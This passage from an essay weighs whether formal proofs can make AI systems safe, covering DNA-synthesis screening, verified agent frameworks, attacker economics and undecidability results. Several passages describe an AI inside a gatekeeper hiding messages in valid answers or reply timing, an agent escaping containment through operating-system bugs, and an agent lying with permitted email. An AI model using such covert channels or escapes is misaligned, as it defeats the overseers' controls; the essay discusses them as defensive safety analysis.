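Dickson also objects that someone with a valid proof about a machine may not know whether the proof describes the machine in front of them, which could have a manufacturing fault or a hidden back door. Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but her 2026 plan still lists the problem among those that need further work.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

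Much of the disagreement about premise 3 is about how a requirement is worded. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI would release biochemical designs only if they were "provably safe for humans", and that DNA synthesisers "would not operate without a proof of safety". Hatfield-Dodds said this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists do not know what much of the material in human cells does.

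Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had assumed a *whitelist*, a list of sequences that a body such as a biosafety board has approved, and had never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. It only has to refuse any sequence that isn't on the list. The critics' reading of the 2023 wording was reasonable, but the whitelist is a much better proposal because the board judges the biology and the proof doesn't have to cover it. The machine will still make a dangerous sequence if the board approves it, and researchers who need a new sequence will have to wait for the board's decision.

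Ammann defended a more ambitious test. She argued that biologists can establish that a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. This is a conservative model in the sense above, and she accepts that it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it is safe only if the biologists' model never overlooks a way into the cell. It also addresses only one kind of harm, and Dickson notes that a sequence could be dangerous without being a virus.

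Even a system that only compares orders with a list can have flaws outside the part covered by proofs. SecureDNA, launched in 2022, screens DNA orders against a secret database of hazards, and its designers had rigorous proofs about the underlying cryptography. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined the rest of the system in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. They found that a protocol meant to let both sides confirm each other's identity worked in only one direction, which under some conditions could weaken the protection of the database. They also found no precise statement of the system's security goals.

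This fits premise 2, but the outcome was encouraging. Sherman and colleagues used formal analysis to find the weakness and check a replacement, which SecureDNA then adopted. Outsiders can write down the missing goals for a system this narrow and test the design against them.

### Judging each target separately

Premise 3 is weakest for ordinary software, including the software around an AI agent. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used Dafny to verify a model of PocketFlow, a small framework that carries out an agent's requests, such as sending data over a network. They represented the AI as a procedure with no code that may return any action, and proved that whatever it returns, the framework lets through only the effects that a written policy allows. A more capable AI cannot break this theorem by making cleverer choices, because the theorem covers every choice.

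The policy could still be wrong, and users have to trust Dafny, its compiler and a little interface code. They also have to trust that every effect passes through the framework, which would be false if the agent exploited a bug in the operating system. Moon and Varshney say that truthfulness is outside the scope of their method, so an agent with permission to send email could use it to lie.

Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't guarantee a good result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which monitors intercepted most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

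The table gives a rough judgement for each class of target.

| Target | Specification | Trusted base and environment | Does premise 3 hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Short enough for people to test | Much the same as for seL4 | No |
| Software around an AI agent | A policy about actions, which leaves out harm from permitted ones | Ordinary, if every effect passes through the software | Partly |
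| DNA synthesiser with a whitelist | Simple, but a board has to judge each sequence | An owner could tamper with the machine | Partly |
| Power grid controller | Physical limits that engineers already use | Demand and equipment, about which there is plenty of data | Partly |
| Self-driving car | Traffic rules with many exceptions | Weather, sensors and other road users | Mostly |
| General AI assistant | No adequate one exists | Everyone who might act on its answers | Yes |

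Ammann similarly thinks the approach suits areas with solid scientific knowledge and no chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not consider it promising for chatbots. She expects many narrow applications to add up to broad coverage. One reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work they could cover, which is probably the most important question here.

Hatfield-Dodds expects the fraction to be too small. He argues that people will use machine learning wherever it does better than explicit software, and that someone will still have to deal with the risks. Omohundro answers that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve anything people want solved. That seems too strong, because neither a patient deciding whether to have an operation nor the patient's doctor can state the problem formally.

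### Premise 4: adversaries and average defect rates

A defect density is an average. It helps predict accidents because ordinary users run into defects more or less by chance, but an attacker needs only one suitable defect and can spend months looking for it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system has 200 components. In 190 of them, the chance of a defect that an attacker could use is 1% each. The other ten are interface code, with a chance of 20% each. If these chances are independent and the attacker finds every such defect, the probability of a successful attack is:

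1 − 0.99^190 × 0.8^10 = 98.4%

Now suppose that the developers prove the 190 better components and remove all their defects. The expected number of defects falls from 3.9 to 2, which is nearly half. But the probability of a successful attack falls only to:

1 − 0.8^10 = 89.3%

If the interface code had been as good as the rest, the same proofs would have cut the probability from 86.6% to 9.6%. Proofs therefore help much more against a determined attacker when the code they don't cover is already good.

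AI is making it more realistic to assume that attackers will find every vulnerability. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a post written from the finders' side, describes 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Three of them dated from 1998 to 2000, so decades of expert review and automated testing had missed them.

Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic expects that attackers may benefit more at first, but that defenders will benefit more in the long run because they can fix bugs before releasing new code. Ammann thinks proof favours defenders more clearly than bug-hunting does. An AI that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, whereas a proof eliminates a whole class of bugs and lets defenders concentrate on the rest.

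Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for proof assumes an AI that can find almost any vulnerability. Such an AI would also look for false assumptions in the proofs, such as the assumption in robustness proofs that arithmetic is exact, so a proof may be necessary against it but is not sufficient.

The AI inside a gatekeeper might also be the adversary. It could hide a message in an answer that passes every check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. With 1,024 acceptable answers, its choice among them could convey ten bits, because 2^10 is 1,024.

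Few useful tasks have only one correct answer, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the AI can convey by choosing among correct answers. A reader of her post pointed out that the AI could also send information through the time it takes to reply. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't rule out leaks through timing either.

### Results that seem to rule out a safety proof

Premise 5 assumes that a safety proof for a general AI could exist. Rice's theorem can seem to rule this out. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

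Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Suppose a verifier could correctly determine, for every AI, whether it is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy some written standard. Someone could then build an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, violates the standard if the verifier approves it, and always meets the standard if not. The verifier would be wrong about this AI, so no verifier can be right about every AI.

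But a developer only needs to verify the AI being built, not every possible AI. A programmer who proves insertion sort correct has chosen a program that is easy to verify, and Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from proved parts in the same way. One of their examples is a filter on a model's outputs that works much like a gatekeeper. It works with any model that always finishes its calculation, but someone still has to define which outputs are bad.

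A trained network is harder to design for proof, although Rice's theorem is not the obstacle. If a network runs for a fixed number of steps on a 1,000-bit input, a computer could in principle check every possible input, but there are 2^1000 of them (about 10^301), too many for any real computer to check.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

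- *Safe.* It never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- *Trusted.* People assume that it is safe.
- *AGI.* It has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof uses a program, G, that queries the AI about whether G will stop. If the AI answers yes, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once. A safe AI can never answer yes, because G would then run forever and the answer would be false. G therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the AI can easily prove this by the same reasoning, but the AI can never give that answer.

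This rules out an AI that is perfectly reliable, known to be so, and at least as good as people on every problem, but it still allows a very useful AI that declines to answer questions about G. "Safe" here refers to avoiding false claims, not avoiding harm. Panigrahy and Sharan say their result leaves room for looser definitions that could still be useful in practice.

Two papers extend these limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit that no amount of computing power can overcome. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), the logical barrier can be avoided only by restricting the programs or the properties in question. Designing for proof imposes such restrictions and so gives up generality.

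### Premise 5: how much risk would remain

Dickson roughly estimates that perfect software would have reduced the failure rate of Mars missions from 50% to 40%. About half of the missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. The estimate assumes that the causes simply add up.

Nobody has comparable figures for a general AI, so the numbers here are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of serious failure. Six of the ten percentage points come from code that developers could prove correct, and four come from everything else. A perfect proof leaves a risk of 4%, and no further work on the proof can reduce it below that floor. In general, if the total risk is T and a share s of it lies in provable code, the remaining risk is:

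T × (1 − s)

| Points in provable code | Points elsewhere | Risk after a perfect proof | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 6 | 4 | 4% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% | 5% |

Premise 5 is true only if less than half of the risk lies in provable code, so it is false in the first two rows. A firewall might resemble the first row. A general assistant probably belongs near the bottom, because it could give someone dangerous advice even if its code ran exactly as written. That placement is a judgement about where the harm would come from, and we can't make it from the software record alone.

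The proof may also change the risk outside the code it covers. In the case with six points of risk in provable code and four elsewhere, the proof leaves a 4% risk. If attackers who can no longer exploit the code try other routes and succeed a third of the time, the risk rises to 6%. If a company trusts the proof enough to use the system on twice as many dangerous tasks, the 4% becomes about 8%. But writing a specification also exposes mistakes, as the SHOLIS provers found. If that work removed one of the four points elsewhere, the risk would fall to 3%.

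These figures compare a proof with doing nothing, but most developers who do not prove their code test it. Suppose that testing and bug-hunting would remove four of the six points in the code and one of the four elsewhere. That would leave 5%, only one point more than a proof alone. Combining a proof with testing and bug-hunting would leave 3%.

There is some evidence that the alternatives can work well. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity, and about twenty other bugs in curl's code. There may therefore have been few serious defects left for a proof of curl to remove. The old OpenSSL vulnerabilities are a reason for caution, however, because earlier searches had missed them for 25 years or more.

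Testing has another advantage for a general AI because a person can often recognise a harmful answer without being able to define harm. Tests can therefore reveal failures that no specification mentions, though only in situations someone thinks to try. Proof is better suited to limits that people can state exactly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proof for keeping an agent within approved systems and for limiting what data can leave them, but acknowledges that it cannot eliminate every risk.

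AI agents can now write most of a proof, so developers no longer have to give up much testing to get one. The people who check the specification are harder to replace, and they could instead spend that time on the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.
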